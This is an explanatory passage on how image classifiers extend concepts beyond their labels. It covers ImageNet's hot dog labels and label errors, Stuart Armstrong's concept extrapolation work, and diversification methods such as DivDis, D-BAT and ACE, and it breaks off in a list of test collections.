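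Volkov and colleagues then checked all 50,000 pictures in the validation set, the part of ImageNet-1k that researchers normally use for testing. They judge about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. In their assessment, 3.8% of the pictures show no object from any of the thousand classes, and another 8.3% show one but have the wrong label. If the hot dog class were typical, about six of its 50 validation pictures would be mislabeled, although error rates surely vary a lot between classes.

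Part of the gap between 0.3% and 12% probably comes from what each group was checking. One validation picture is labelled "Saharan horned viper". Somebody who only has to confirm that label will see a horned snake and probably say yes. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled the snake as a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert. They also rewrote class definitions to fit the pictures, so some labels became right or wrong because the definition changed. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" refers in WordNet to spikes of grain, but most of its pictures show corn on the cob and other forms of corn. "Tiger cat" contains striped tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. A class's name is evidently an unreliable guide to the pictures in it, which are what a classifier learns from.

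Many pictures also have more than one correct label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, had several annotators judge each picture in a selected subset, and 21.6% of the pictures had several valid labels. Asking workers only whether a picture shows a hot dog can't reveal this, because they have no chance to report that it also shows a pretzel. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set, and 14.9% of their pictures had several labels. Volkov and colleagues found 33.3%, which they attribute to having first told annotators to label every visible object. They later limited this to objects a viewer notices immediately, because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

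Some apparent mistakes by classifiers are therefore mistakes in the labels. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed by hand every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a part of ImageNet that already allowed several labels per picture. The best models of the time scored over 97% on it. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct, which raised the models' scores, but the reviewers judged about 40% to be obviously wrong.

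The newer audit has limitations. Its seven annotators were all European, were not experts on animal species, and covered only the validation pictures. On a set of difficult pictures where the model GPT-4o disagreed with them, they eventually accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time.

### Why a good test score doesn't establish the concept

The competition's standard measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among a model's five highest-scoring labels. The winning figure fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the organisers then retired the classification contest because it had essentially served its purpose. In 2017 Clark gave a different reason, that researchers had begun to overfit the dataset by tuning their models to its peculiarities.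 Fei-Fei Li, one of ImageNet's creators, had just told him that "vision is not solved". According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), better ImageNet scores show better image classification only under certain conditions.

ImageNet's test pictures of hot dogs went through the same search and the same yes-or-no check as the training pictures, so both sets contain mostly things that turn up in a search for hot dogs and that workers readily accept as hot dogs. If all 50 hot dogs in the validation set are frankfurters in split buns, a classifier that relies on the sausage and one that relies on the bun can both get all 50 right. If two of the 50 are corn dogs, the classifier that relies on the bun misses them, but its accuracy over the 50,000 pictures falls by 0.004 percentage points, too little to notice.

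A classifier can even gain from learning the collection's mistakes. Volkov and colleagues tested EVA-02, the most accurate classifier in their comparison, on the 48,114 validation pictures that contain an object from the list. The original label is wrong for about 4,150 of them. EVA-02 agreed with the original label on about 43,940 pictures, but at most about 42,570 of those can have a valid original label, so it must have returned the same wrong label that crowd workers had confirmed in at least 1,370 cases. That is a third of the 4,150 mislabeled pictures, and roughly as often as it returned a valid label for them.

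EVA-02 would not normally have trained on the validation labels, so it probably learned at least some of these errors from training pictures with similar errors. Others are natural confusions, since a classifier and a crowd worker could each independently mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper. Correcting thousands of labels barely changed EVA-02's score, which rose from 91.33% to 91.38%. Three multimodal models, which take both text and pictures and depend less on ImageNet's labels, gained between 5 and 6 points.

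Test scores are also weak evidence of which part of the picture a classifier uses. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each labelled object tightly, EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% to 58%. They think this is mainly because such classifiers train on full pictures and do badly on small crops, so the fall doesn't prove that EVA-02 relied mostly on the surroundings. The surroundings are often a good clue. The audit includes two photographs of people with white cream on their skin, and only the setting suggests that it is body paint in the one taken at a festival and sunscreen in the one taken at a beach. But if most hot dogs in a test set appear with napkins and mustard, the test can't reveal whether a classifier relies on the napkins and mustard.

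### How far better labels and harder tests can help

Beyer and colleagues make a good case for repairing ImageNet. Recent classifiers showed substantially smaller gains with their new labels than with the original ones, which suggests that some of the reported progress came from fitting quirks of the original labelling. They also found that their procedure had largely remedied the errors, and concluded that ImageNet remained a powerful benchmark. Allowing several labels per picture is also an obvious improvement, because a classifier that answers "pretzel" for the stadium tray is no longer marked wrong when the picture came from a search for something else.

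More detailed labels can also test particular extensions of a category. Volkov and colleagues marked pictures in which an object is a toy, a drawing or some other imitation. They had to decide, for example, whether a toy gun is a gun, and they labelled a woollen cucumber both "cucumber" and "wool". Every model they tested was less accurate on single-label pictures with imitations. Accuracy fell by almost 10 points for EfficientNetV2, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, but by only 1 to 2 points for the multimodal models. This difference would not be visible in overall accuracy, since only 410 of the pictures showed imitations.

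Harder test sets are another remedy, as long as their labels are sound. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 of the obvious mistakes into a set on which a good model should be nearly perfect. Larger sets may have more label errors than ImageNet. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues took pictures on which two quite different models agreed and counted how often the label contradicted both. Across six test sets derived from ImageNet, this happened 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as in ImageNet. The ratio was highest for the pictures from *Natural Adversarial Examples*, which were chosen because they fool classifiers, so in some of these cases both models are probably wrong and the label is right.

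These repairs bring test scores closer to what people would say about the pictures in the collection. They help less with objects that the search and the check kept out. Corrected labels can't show what a classifier does with a sausage in pretzel dough if the test set doesn't contain one, and if it does, the auditors may remove it. Volkov and colleagues leave pictures with no valid class out of their accuracy figures, which is fair to the models but removes some of the oddest objects. For the remaining pictures, a shared table with one definition per class makes the labels consistent, but it still records only one answer where people would split 60 to 40.

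A test of the hot dog concept would need the pictures that ImageNet's procedure tends to leave out, such as plain sausages, empty buns, corn dogs and sausages in other kinds of dough. It would also need the share of people who consider each one a hot dog. Spencer's 150 lookalikes are a small start, but each picture has only a single yes-or-no label.

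## Labels that fit more than one concept

ImageNet's hot dog labels fit several rules, partly because few of its pictures show a plain sausage or an empty bun. Stuart Armstrong has studied the same problem using labelled pictures in which the features always appear together. In his simplest example, double MNIST, each picture shows one handwritten digit above another, both taken from the standard MNIST collection. A 0 above a 0 is labelled "zero", a 1 above a 1 is labelled "one", and the labelled pictures include no other combinations.

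People see two possible rules, one for the top digit and one for the bottom. Armstrong told AXRP that there are hundreds of usable features, since every piece of every digit works too. A classifier could check only for the upper left curve of the top zero and still label every picture correctly.

Unlabelled pictures can narrow down the possible concepts. Suppose we cut each of the two digits into quarters, and each quarter can come from a 0 or a 1. That allows $2^8$, or 256, kinds of picture, and the labels cover two of them. A rule can give either label to each of the other 254 kinds, so $2^{254}$ rules fit the labels. But if the classifier also receives unlabelled pictures, and they all show a whole 0 above a whole 1 or the reverse, it has only two new kinds to label. There are four ways to do this. One rule follows the top digit and another follows the bottom digit. A third gives the label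 "zero" if either digit is a 0, and the fourth does so only if both are.

Armstrong found that unlabelled pictures like these determine which features are worth treating separately. If the new pictures instead joined the left half of a 0 to the right half of a 1, the useful features would be the halves. For hot dogs, new photographs of plain sausages and empty buns would separate the sausage from the bun. If every sausage were still in a bun but half had no mustard, the photographs would separate only the mustard.

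The rule that requires both digits matters for food because WordNet's definition of a hot dog requires the sausage and the bun together. A method that looks only for single features would find "sausage" and "bun" but miss that the definition requires both.

### Faces with words on them

In 2022 Aligned AI released a benchmark based on the same idea. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes pictures of faces with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. In the labelled set, every smiling face has "HAPPY" on it and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled set mixes all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm must use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told which combination each unlabelled picture shows. A separate set with equal numbers of each combination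 tests the classifiers.

A smiling face with "SAD" written on it has no correct label yet. In the labelled pictures, the expression and the text always match, so they could have been collected to train either an emotion detector or a text reader. Aligned AI plans for the algorithm to show a person one such ambiguous picture to label. The person's answer determines which of the two classifiers to use on every later picture.

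The task is harder at a low mix rate, which is Aligned AI's term for the share of unlabelled pictures whose word conflicts with the expression. At a mix rate of 10%, Aligned AI's own method, which it had not yet published, scored 92.5%. Its average score over mix rates from 0 to 30% was 90.3%. The realistic starting point is 75%, so these scores are less impressive than they look. If both of an algorithm's classifiers go by the word, one is always right and the other is right half the time on the balanced test set, which averages to 75%. A score of 92.5% is 70% of the way from 75% to 100%.

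Readers of the post raised two good points about how much the task depends on human knowledge. One observed that the task resembles clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups. An algorithm could sort the pictures into four clusters, match two of them to the labelled pictures, and get the two classifiers by labelling the other two "happy" and "sad" in either order. But it would have to be told that those two clusters should get different labels. Labelling both "happy" or both "sad" would fit the labelled pictures equally well and produce the either-or and both-together rules from double MNIST.

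Another reader asked what would stop someone from cropping each picture so that one classifier sees only the face and the other only the word. The answer was that this would be cheating, because it uses a person's knowledge of what the features are. The reader who had suggested clustering replied that a company buying such a system would want that knowledge built in. Aligned AI agreed, and said it intended the method to help engineers who already know their subject deal with features that separate unexpectedly. Armstrong similarly conceded to AXRP that having only two classifiers is "a human judgment of what features are important".

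### Cows, camels and dumbbells

The printed words are artificial, but ordinary photographs can have the same problem. Armstrong borrows an example from other researchers in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could learn the animals and another the ground, and both would be right about every training picture. An unlabelled photograph of a cow on a beach would be enough to tell them apart. A person would know from the words "cow" and "camel" which classifier to keep, but the training procedure treats them only as two different labels, so "grass" and "sand" would work equally well. The animal also has several features that usually occur together, such as body shape and coat texture.

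In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google started with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to make a trained network respond more strongly to a chosen label. They also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs, because the method didn't work well otherwise. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

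Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the training pictures perhaps never showed the network a dumbbell without an arm holding it. This was a guess, and their post reports no count of those pictures. The images are good evidence that arms raised the network's dumbbell score. They don't show that the network would fail to label a dumbbell lying on the floor, or that it would label an empty-handed arm as a dumbbell. Someone would have to test the network on such pictures to find out.

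Armstrong has suggested that a classifier could handle such cases by splitting its category into parts, such as "metal with knobs" and "flexed arms". An image of an arm without a dumbbell would then score high on one part and low on the other. When the scores differ in this way, the classifier could attach a warning to its answer or ask users which part they care about.

One reader objected that this split already assumes human common sense. A network might just as well divide the picture into "hand holding a metal handle", "knobs" and "forearm", or into hundreds of edges. To divide it as people do, the network may need to represent solid objects that partly hide one another in three-dimensional space. Armstrong replied that the names were only for human readers, and that the method needs only some detectable difference between the new picture and the old ones. That reply is fair if the classifier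 only has to flag the new picture as different, but weaker if it must also produce a useful question, because a person can say whether arms matter but probably can't say whether edge number 212 does.

### Definitions by example

Armstrong explains the mismatch between labels and concepts by separating two things people often call definitions. An ostensive definition consists of examples, as when a parent points at several dogs, says "dog" each time, and relies on the child to work out the rest. A distinction is any test that separates members from non-members among the things we expect to encounter.

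In his notation, $E$ is the environment, meaning the set of objects one expects to encounter, and $S$ is the set of examples. The learner extends $S$ to a natural category $S_E$, which contains the examples and lies inside the environment:

$$S \subset S_E \subset E$$

The distinction is a function $d$ that returns 1 for everything in $S_E$ and 0 for everything else in $E$. Only one function on $E$ does this, because the definition gives its value for every member of $E$. But many different tests can compute $d$ on $E$, and they may give different answers for anything outside $E$.

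Suppose $E$ is the food in a canteen that sells hot dogs, soup, salad and burgers. The test "reddish cylinder in a tan strip" picks out the hot dogs perfectly, and so does "sausage in a split bun". Then the canteen adds a vegetarian option, a carrot in a bun. The colour test accepts the carrot, and it rejects a pale veal sausage in a bun, which most people would probably call a hot dog. Someone who had learned from the examples could check what the carrot and the veal sausage have in common with the original hot dogs, but the colour test uses only the features that distinguished hot dogs from the other food in the old canteen.

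Armstrong gives the example of an environment where all dogs are small and black and nothing else is. The test "small and black" works until the learner meets black rocks and white poodles. Armstrong also uses the story in which Plato defined humans as featherless bipeds and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Plato didn't consider whether the chicken might be human. He added "with broad flat nails" to the definition, which suggests that he already had a concept of a human and that the definition was only a test for it.

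Armstrong thinks neural networks go wrong on unfamiliar pictures because they keep using a learned distinction where we wanted them to extend the examples. This describes the carrot well, but the theory leaves "natural" largely undefined. Any extension has to be computed by some procedure, and that procedure is itself a test. We call an extension natural, rather than a mere distinction, because people find it sensible. Armstrong says that he assumes a single natural extension for simplicity and that there could be many. If 60 people in 100 call the sausage in pretzel dough a hot dog and 40 don't, there is no single new $S_E$.

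The surroundings are also important in his theory. As one reader noted, pointing at a dog in the street conveys that the lamp posts and cars are not dogs. A learner gets information from the rest of $E$ as well as from $S$, just as a hot dog classifier's boundary depends on its "not hotdog" pictures. Armstrong adds that people rarely learn a category from its examples alone. A child who sees a dog for the first time already knows about animals and can assume that this one also changes its pose and will still be the same dog tomorrow.

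### Extending a category in two steps

When a learner extends a category as its environment grows, the result can depend on the order in which it meets new objects. Armstrong again starts with small black dogs as the examples. In one version, the learner next enters an environment that also contains wolves and Saint Bernards, and extends "dog" to include both. Starting from this larger category, it then meets every kind of animal and extends the category to something like "dogs and wolves". A learner that went straight from the small black dogs to the full range of animals would more likely have settled on dogs.

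The middle stage can also make the category smaller. If the learner had excluded Saint Bernards at that stage for being too large, it might have ended up with "small dogs".

In an illustration with invented numbers, a frankfurter in a split bun sits at 0 on a line, a sausage in pretzel dough at 2, and a sausage roll at 4. The learner accepts anything within 2 of an example, and everything it accepts becomes another example. If its first example is the frankfurter, it accepts the sausage in pretzel dough and then the sausage roll.

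| What arrives | Sausage in pretzel dough | Sausage roll |
|---|---|---|
| Both together | accepted | rejected |
| Sausage roll first | accepted | rejected |
| Sausage in pretzel dough first | accepted | accepted |

In the last row, the sausage roll is too far from the frankfurter but close enough to the sausage in pretzel dough, which was just accepted. People don't always accept every step in such a chain. Hampton found that they called car seats chairs but not furniture.

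The same thing could happen to a classifier if its owners retrain it on pictures that an earlier version labelled, because each round would use the previous round's guesses as examples. The toy version avoids the drift in the last row if it keeps the original examples separate, always measures from those, and adds a new one only after a person has confirmed it. But the category then expands only as fast as people can check new examples.

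### Rules that depend on irrelevant features

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised what is probably the most serious objection to the theory. The blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, gets longer almost every day, and each new length is a feature that no earlier day had. Any concept could keep its usual meaning as the blockchain grows, or reverse it once the blockchain passes a length it has not yet reached. Both versions fit everything seen so far. Filan asked whether this means that concepts are always splitting into different versions.

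The same training labels can fit more than one concept. This is a version of an old puzzle about the made-up colour "grue", which applies to things that are green before some future date and blue afterwards. All the emeralds found so far are both green and grue. For a food classifier, the pattern on the plate could play the role of the date. If no training picture shows a particular pattern, the rule "hot dog, unless the plate has this pattern, in which case pretzel" fits the training pictures as well as the rule "hot dog" does.

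Armstrong agreed that concepts constantly split in this sense and that the number of possible extensions keeps growing. But he thinks the number of acceptable extensions does not keep growing, and he gave several reasons for ignoring the others.

One reason a classifier might learn the intended rule is simplicity. A rule with an exception for a plate pattern takes longer to state than the same rule without it, so a learner that prefers short rules will drop the exception. Armstrong said he didn't want to rely much on this, and he was right to be cautious, because the intended rule isn't always the simplest. "Contains a sausage" is shorter than "contains a sausage in a bun", and reading a printed word may well be easier for a network than recognising a smile.

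Armstrong gave more weight to the absence of such reversals in what people say and do. If Filan wanted his bank balance to go down after a certain date, there would presumably be some sign beforehand. People would also say, if asked, that they don't want their preferences to reverse for no reason. He acknowledged that this argument needs assumptions about how statements relate to values, since he has argued elsewhere that observing behaviour alone can't establish values. Given those assumptions, the argument is good when the learner has access to what people say. But a classifier trained only on labelled photographs has no record of anyone dismissing plate patterns as irrelevant.

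Armstrong also argued that the odd extensions tend to cancel out. For every extension in which a value reverses on some date, another doubles its strength, and there is no reason to prefer either. Filan asked why averaging wouldn't leave a person indifferent, since the average of a value and its opposite is zero. Armstrong replied with a different pair, saying that for somebody who has always valued human life about equally, suddenly not valuing it and suddenly valuing it twice as much are equally valid departures that tend to cancel out.

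The arithmetic supports that answer if a constant value of 1 is either lost or doubled, because the results, 0 and 2, average exactly 1. It works less well for the full reversals that Filan had asked about. A reversal gives −1, which averages 0.5 with the doubling, so exact cancellation would need a tripling. Cancellation doesn't work for categories, because a food can't be a hot dog twice over. If one rule classifies a food as a hot dog (1) and an equally weighted rule doesn't (0), the average is 0.5, and no third rule can bring it back to 1. The average gets close to 1 only if the rule that gives 0 starts with very little weight. If that weight is one part in a thousand, for instance, the average is 0.999.

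That starting weight is a prior, as in the Bayesian account of word learning, and Filan made the same point in the interview. He had also contrasted the blockchain with a change that turned off everyone's consciousness. Both are new features of the world, and it takes human judgement to tell that the first is trivial and the second is enormous. Armstrong agreed and suggested that programmers could hand-code some of that judgement, for example as a rule that values don't reverse for no reason, and then test whether it helps.

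Filan's objection shows that the examples and the new pictures can't determine the right extension by themselves, so something has to rank the possible extensions beforehand. It doesn't show that extending concepts is impossible. The same puzzle applies to all learning from experience, and networks do learn to recognise hot dogs on plates they have never seen. Armstrong has a mathematical framework for comparing an old set of features with a new one, but he said it is general enough to describe both successes and failures. He believed that the intended extension usually ranks close behind the best-fitting one, but said he had not proven this. He expected experiments to decide the matter more than theory.

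### Noticing that a category no longer fits

In 2026 Armstrong returned to the subject with a series of posts on what he now calls value generalisation. He says people handle a new situation in three steps: they notice that it is unfamiliar, work out which concepts apply, and weigh those concepts to reach a verdict. He claims that standard classifiers fail at the first step and keep applying the same rule unless somebody retrains them.

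His example is a classifier that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies but responded to the snow behind the wolves. It is poor evidence, because the researchers who built that classifier deliberately chose training pictures that would make it fail. *An AI System Does Not Always Do as We Intended* rejects the husky story as a warning about real systems and offers better examples. In a 2017 study, networks meant to determine a person's gender from the texture of the iris turned out to depend heavily on mascara. A 2019 study found that a commercial tool for diagnosing skin cancer was heavily influenced by the purple marks that doctors draw next to suspicious spots.

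These cases support the claim that classifiers keep using a rule where it no longer works, but they don't quite show that the network has no information about the change. Dietterich and Guyer found that the highest raw score separates known from new objects fairly well when the new categories are easy, so a weak signal is available, although an ordinary classifier doesn't use it.

Armstrong recognises that acting on the signal would raise a further problem. New situations come up all the time, and the system has to flag only those that differ in a way that matters. A hot dog on an unfamiliar plate and a carrot in a bun are both new, and flagging only the carrot requires the judgement about relevance that Filan had asked about four years earlier.

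Armstrong thinks language models have a related weakness, and he tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a disguised version of the Plato story. In his prompt, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is small, pale and a bit stupid, and so not a real human. The model replied that the fellow was human. Its reply mentioned the resemblance to Plato and Diogenes, but not the possibility that the fellow was a plucked chicken. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, and this was one answer to one prompt. Many people would probably have answered the same way.

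A reader objected that the weakness is in the description. Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas a short phrase such as "a featherless biped" gives a language model only about 83 bits of information, by this reader's estimate. Armstrong agreed that a system trained to describe scenes could solve this puzzle, but he expects it to fail on some other scene. He says the continued need for human oversight of self-driving cars suggests this. Another reader thought that language models generalise worse than people but that critics exaggerate the difference.

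Armstrong conceded that both sides can read the evidence as confirmation. Each time engineers fix a failure, optimists count the fix as support for their view and pessimists wait for the next failure. His claim is also so broad that almost any error by an AI system could seem to support it. In *Value generalisation theory of change* he counts adversarial examples, misused performance measures and several other problems as failures to generalise. A fairer test would be whether a system built on his approach notices relevant changes that other systems miss. He reports promising early results but has said he won't share all the details of the plan.

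### Training on more edge cases

A more conventional remedy is to include the awkward cases in the training data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes this for AI systems that have to make ethical decisions, using forks as an example. Its author worked for about two decades in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain, including one that learned to recognise everyday objects.

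The post compares the training data to an island. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is near the shore. A wooden fork with two tines, seen against the light from below a glass table, is far out to sea. If the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, with training examples on either side. If they have three to five, a fork with two or six is in a bay, because its number of tines is outside the range but its material, lighting and overall shape are familiar. The sausage in pretzel dough is also in a bay, since only the bread is unusual.

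For the bays, the post recommends adding edge cases and thinking carefully about how the system should classify them. It also recommends varying features that shouldn't matter, such as the patterns on the forks' surfaces. In practice, this answers Filan's objection for any irrelevant feature someone thinks to vary. For example, a network trained on images of hot dogs on hundreds of different plates is less likely to depend on the plate.

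Someone has to list the features, and this is difficult. One reader asked how to identify the relevant dimensions for a language model and worried that covering even a slightly larger space would leave the data far too sparse. For example, if pictures vary in 20 independent ways and we widen each range by half, the space becomes $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, times as large. The author replied that nobody knows how to describe these dimensions well. Another reader thought measurement was the hardest part, because an edge case used in training no longer tests whether the system can handle edge cases.

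Extra examples also can't determine the right label. The fork post describes two tines as a case where people might wonder whether the object is really a fork. Mordvintsev and colleagues had written that a fork needs a handle and "2-4 tines", which clearly includes the two-tined fork and excludes the five-tined one that the post suggests training on. Whoever labels the edge cases has to decide which ones count as forks, and the classifier will learn those decisions.

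A classifier could also avoid the choice by rejecting every doubtful object. Taylor et al. (2016) listed as an open problem how to train classifiers that exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases. Such a classifier would reject the sausage in pretzel dough even if most people would call it a hot dog. That policy makes sense for identifying edible mushrooms, where a wrong "yes" is much worse than a wrong "no", but less sense for finding all the hot dogs on a menu.

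Labelling edge cases in advance works best when people can predict which features will stop appearing together. Armstrong's approach is meant for the separations they fail to predict, because new pictures reveal these and a person needs to answer only one question about each. But the question is useful only if one of the candidate rules is the intended one. Armstrong told AXRP that most machine learning methods produce a single candidate, and that getting the right rule among the candidates is harder than picking it out.

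## Training classifiers to disagree about new images

Ordinary training gives a classifier a single rule. If that rule depends on the bun, the classifier has no sausage rule to switch to when a person points out that a carrot in a bun is not a hot dog. Several research groups have therefore tried training a network to learn more than one rule. Each rule has to fit the labelled pictures, and training penalises rules that give similar answers about a set of new, unlabelled pictures. A person then labels a few of the new pictures to determine which rule to keep.

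Each rule is usually a head, which is a copy of the network's last step. Each head has its own weights, so two heads receive the same representation of a picture but can score it differently. In the toy classifier, one head could put all its weight on "sausage" and another on "split bun".

Two classifiers trained independently tend to learn much the same rule, because networks tend to learn whichever feature is easiest. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) showed this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with Waterbirds, a dataset that combines pictures of birds with backgrounds of water or land. In the version they used, every labelled waterbird was on water and every labelled landbird was on land. They reported worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Two independently trained networks reached only 36.0%, even with a few extra labels to pick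 the better one, while two heads trained to give different answers reached 82.4%.

How much the heads should differ depends on the new pictures. A sausage rule and a bun rule will often give different answers if the pictures include many carrots in buns, but rarely if nearly all are ordinary hot dogs. The share of new pictures on which the two rules differ, here called the mix rate, largely determines which of the methods below works.

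### Independent answers or opposite answers

Lee, Yao and Finn's method is called DivDis. It trains the heads so that one head's answer about a new picture reveals as little as possible about the other's. For two heads, the penalty is their mutual information:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} P(a,b)\,\ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P_1(a)\,P_2(b)}$$

Here $P(a,b)$ is the share of new pictures that the first head labels $a$ and the second labels $b$, and $P_1(a)$ and $P_2(b)$ are the shares for each head separately. If the heads' labels are independent, each fraction equals 1 and the penalty is zero. If the heads always give the same label and each labels half the pictures "hot dog", the penalty is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

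Two heads that always give opposite answers also get a penalty of 0.69. Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a head that reverses all of another head's answers still depends on the same features. A head could bring the penalty to zero by labelling every new picture a hot dog, so DivDis adds a term that keeps each head's share of "hot dog" answers near an expected value, such as the share in the labelled pictures.

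D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Agree to Disagree*, rewards opposite answers. It normally uses separate networks instead of heads on a shared one. It trains one network in the ordinary way, then trains another to fit the same labels while contradicting the existing network on the new pictures. If the two networks give "hot dog" probabilities of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the penalty for a new picture is

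$$-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)\,p_2\big)$$

The expression in the brackets is the probability that the networks' answers differ if each answer is sampled from that network's probabilities. The penalty is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. They point to a task in which the two intended rules give opposite answers on every new example, which DivDis counts as no diversity at all. This is a good objection for that task, but most collections of new images also contain ordinary examples on which the intended rules agree.

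Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found that which penalty works better depends on the data. In their simplest test, the examples are points in a square. The labelled points occupy two diagonally opposite quarters, so a vertical line and a horizontal line both separate them. They assumed that ordinary training finds the horizontal line and that the intended rule is the vertical one. When all the new points lie in the other two quarters (a mix rate of 1), D-BAT's penalty leads to the vertical line and DivDis's leads to a diagonal one. When the new points cover all four quarters evenly (a mix rate of 0.5), DivDis's penalty leads to the vertical line. D-BAT's leads to the horizontal line with the two labels swapped, even though this gets the labelled points wrong.

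They saw the same pattern in pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from the value that suited each method.

### Disagreement on selected pictures

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, September 2025) describes ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a method in which the user sets only a lower bound on the mix rate instead of assuming a particular value. ACE finds the new pictures on which the heads already differ most, trains the heads to differ more confidently on those, and applies no disagreement penalty to the rest.

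Suppose the labelled pictures show ordinary hot dogs and bowls of soup, so that "contains a sausage" and "contains a bun" both fit the labels. The ten new pictures show four ordinary hot dogs, four bowls of soup and two carrots in buns. Early in training, the two heads give almost the same answers, except for small accidental differences on the carrots. The numbers in this table are invented, and each of the last two columns gives the probability of one kind of disagreement.

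| New picture | Head A: probability of "hot dog" | Head B: probability of "hot dog" | A says no, B says yes | A says yes, B says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each of four hot dogs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| each of four bowls of soup | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| carrot in a bun, picture 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| carrot in a bun, picture 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

For picture 1, Head A says no with a probability of 0.6 and Head B says yes with a probability of 0.7, and multiplying them gives 0.42. With a lower bound of 0.2, ACE selects the two largest values in the last two columns, because 0.2 times ten is two. These are 0.42 and 0.33, so it selects both carrots, with Head A saying no and Head B saying yes. The penalty for each selected picture is

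$$-\ln(1-p_A) - \ln p_B$$

which is about 0.87 for picture 1 and 1.11 for picture 2. To reduce it, Head A has to become more confident that the carrots are not hot dogs, and Head B more confident that they are. Both heads still have to accept the labelled hot dogs and reject the soup. The easiest way for Head A to do all this is probably to rely on the sausage, and for Head B to rely on the bun.

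Suppose training succeeds and the heads become perfectly confident detectors of sausages and buns. ACE's penalty is then zero, but DivDis and D-BAT would still penalise them. Head A accepts four of the ten pictures and Head B accepts six. If their answers were independent, they would differ on 52% of the pictures (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6), but they differ on only 20%. DivDis's penalty is about 0.29, so it would push the heads to disagree about some ordinary hot dogs or soups too. D-BAT's penalty would be infinite, because the heads agree with certainty about eight pictures.

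Daniels and colleagues prove the general result for two concepts. Under DivDis, the correct pair of classifiers gets the lowest possible disagreement penalty only at the mix rate that makes the concepts independent, which is 0.5 when each concept applies to half the pictures. Under D-BAT, this happens only at a mix rate of 1. Under ACE, it happens whenever the assumed share of each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true share. They acknowledge that giving the correct pair the lowest possible penalty doesn't guarantee success. Ordinary training does this too, but two identical bun detectors would do just as well on the labelled pictures.

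By default, ACE also assumes that the two kinds of disagreement (A rejects and B accepts, or A accepts and B rejects) are equally common. With a lower bound of 0.2, it would select one picture for each kind. In the example, it would pick carrot 1 for one and carrot 2 for the other, and so train each head to classify two nearly identical pictures differently. A plain sausage among the new pictures would fix this, because the sausage detector would accept it and the bun detector would reject it.

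The worked example therefore uses ACE's other version, which pools both kinds of disagreement before selecting. Daniels and colleagues use it for their more realistic collections, where one kind is much more common than the other. In their collection of faces, the two kinds make up 49% and 1% of the target pictures. In their comparisons, the choice of version significantly affects performance, so the user has to know something about the kinds of disagreement as well as how common they are.

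ACE selects pictures afresh in each batch, which contains 64 new pictures in the image experiments. It raises the lower bound gradually from zero, which gives the heads time to learn the labelled pictures before ACE starts to amplify their differences.

### Choosing between the heads

To choose a head, a person labels the new pictures on which the heads' probabilities differ most, and DivDis keeps the head that labels the most pictures correctly. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels, but one was enough for the pictures of digits and vehicles. In the hot dog example, the person would label a carrot in a bun "not hot dog", and DivDis would keep Head A.

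A person may be able to choose between the heads without labelling a new picture. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that a prediction depends on, to a labelled picture of a digit and a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but one head's prediction depended on the digit and the other's on the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle is the intended feature can choose the right head from that picture alone.

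Even so, Head A hasn't learned that a hot dog also needs a bun. "Contains a sausage" and "contains a sausage in a bun" give the same answers on all ten new pictures, and Lee and colleagues treat two rules as equivalent if they agree on every new picture. Adding a picture of a plain sausage would distinguish the two rules. If a person then labelled both the plain sausage and the carrot in a bun "not hot dog", Head A would be wrong about the sausage and Head B about the carrot, so choosing between the heads wouldn't produce the right classifier.

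Choosing one head also works poorly for objects that people classify differently. If 60 people in 100 call the sausage in pretzel dough a hot dog, a randomly chosen person has a 60% chance of selecting the sausage head and a 40% chance of selecting the bun head. The classifier would then give everyone the chosen head's confident answer. Daniels and colleagues suggest that users could instead keep all the heads and estimate uncertainty from the heads' disagreement. This is better than false confidence, but averaging one confident yes and one confident no gives 0.5 whether 60 or 90 people in 100 say yes.

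### Tests at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six collections in which two concepts always matched in the labelled data. Four of the six contain pictures:

- handwritten digits joined to pictures of clothing
- handwritten digits joined to cars and trucks
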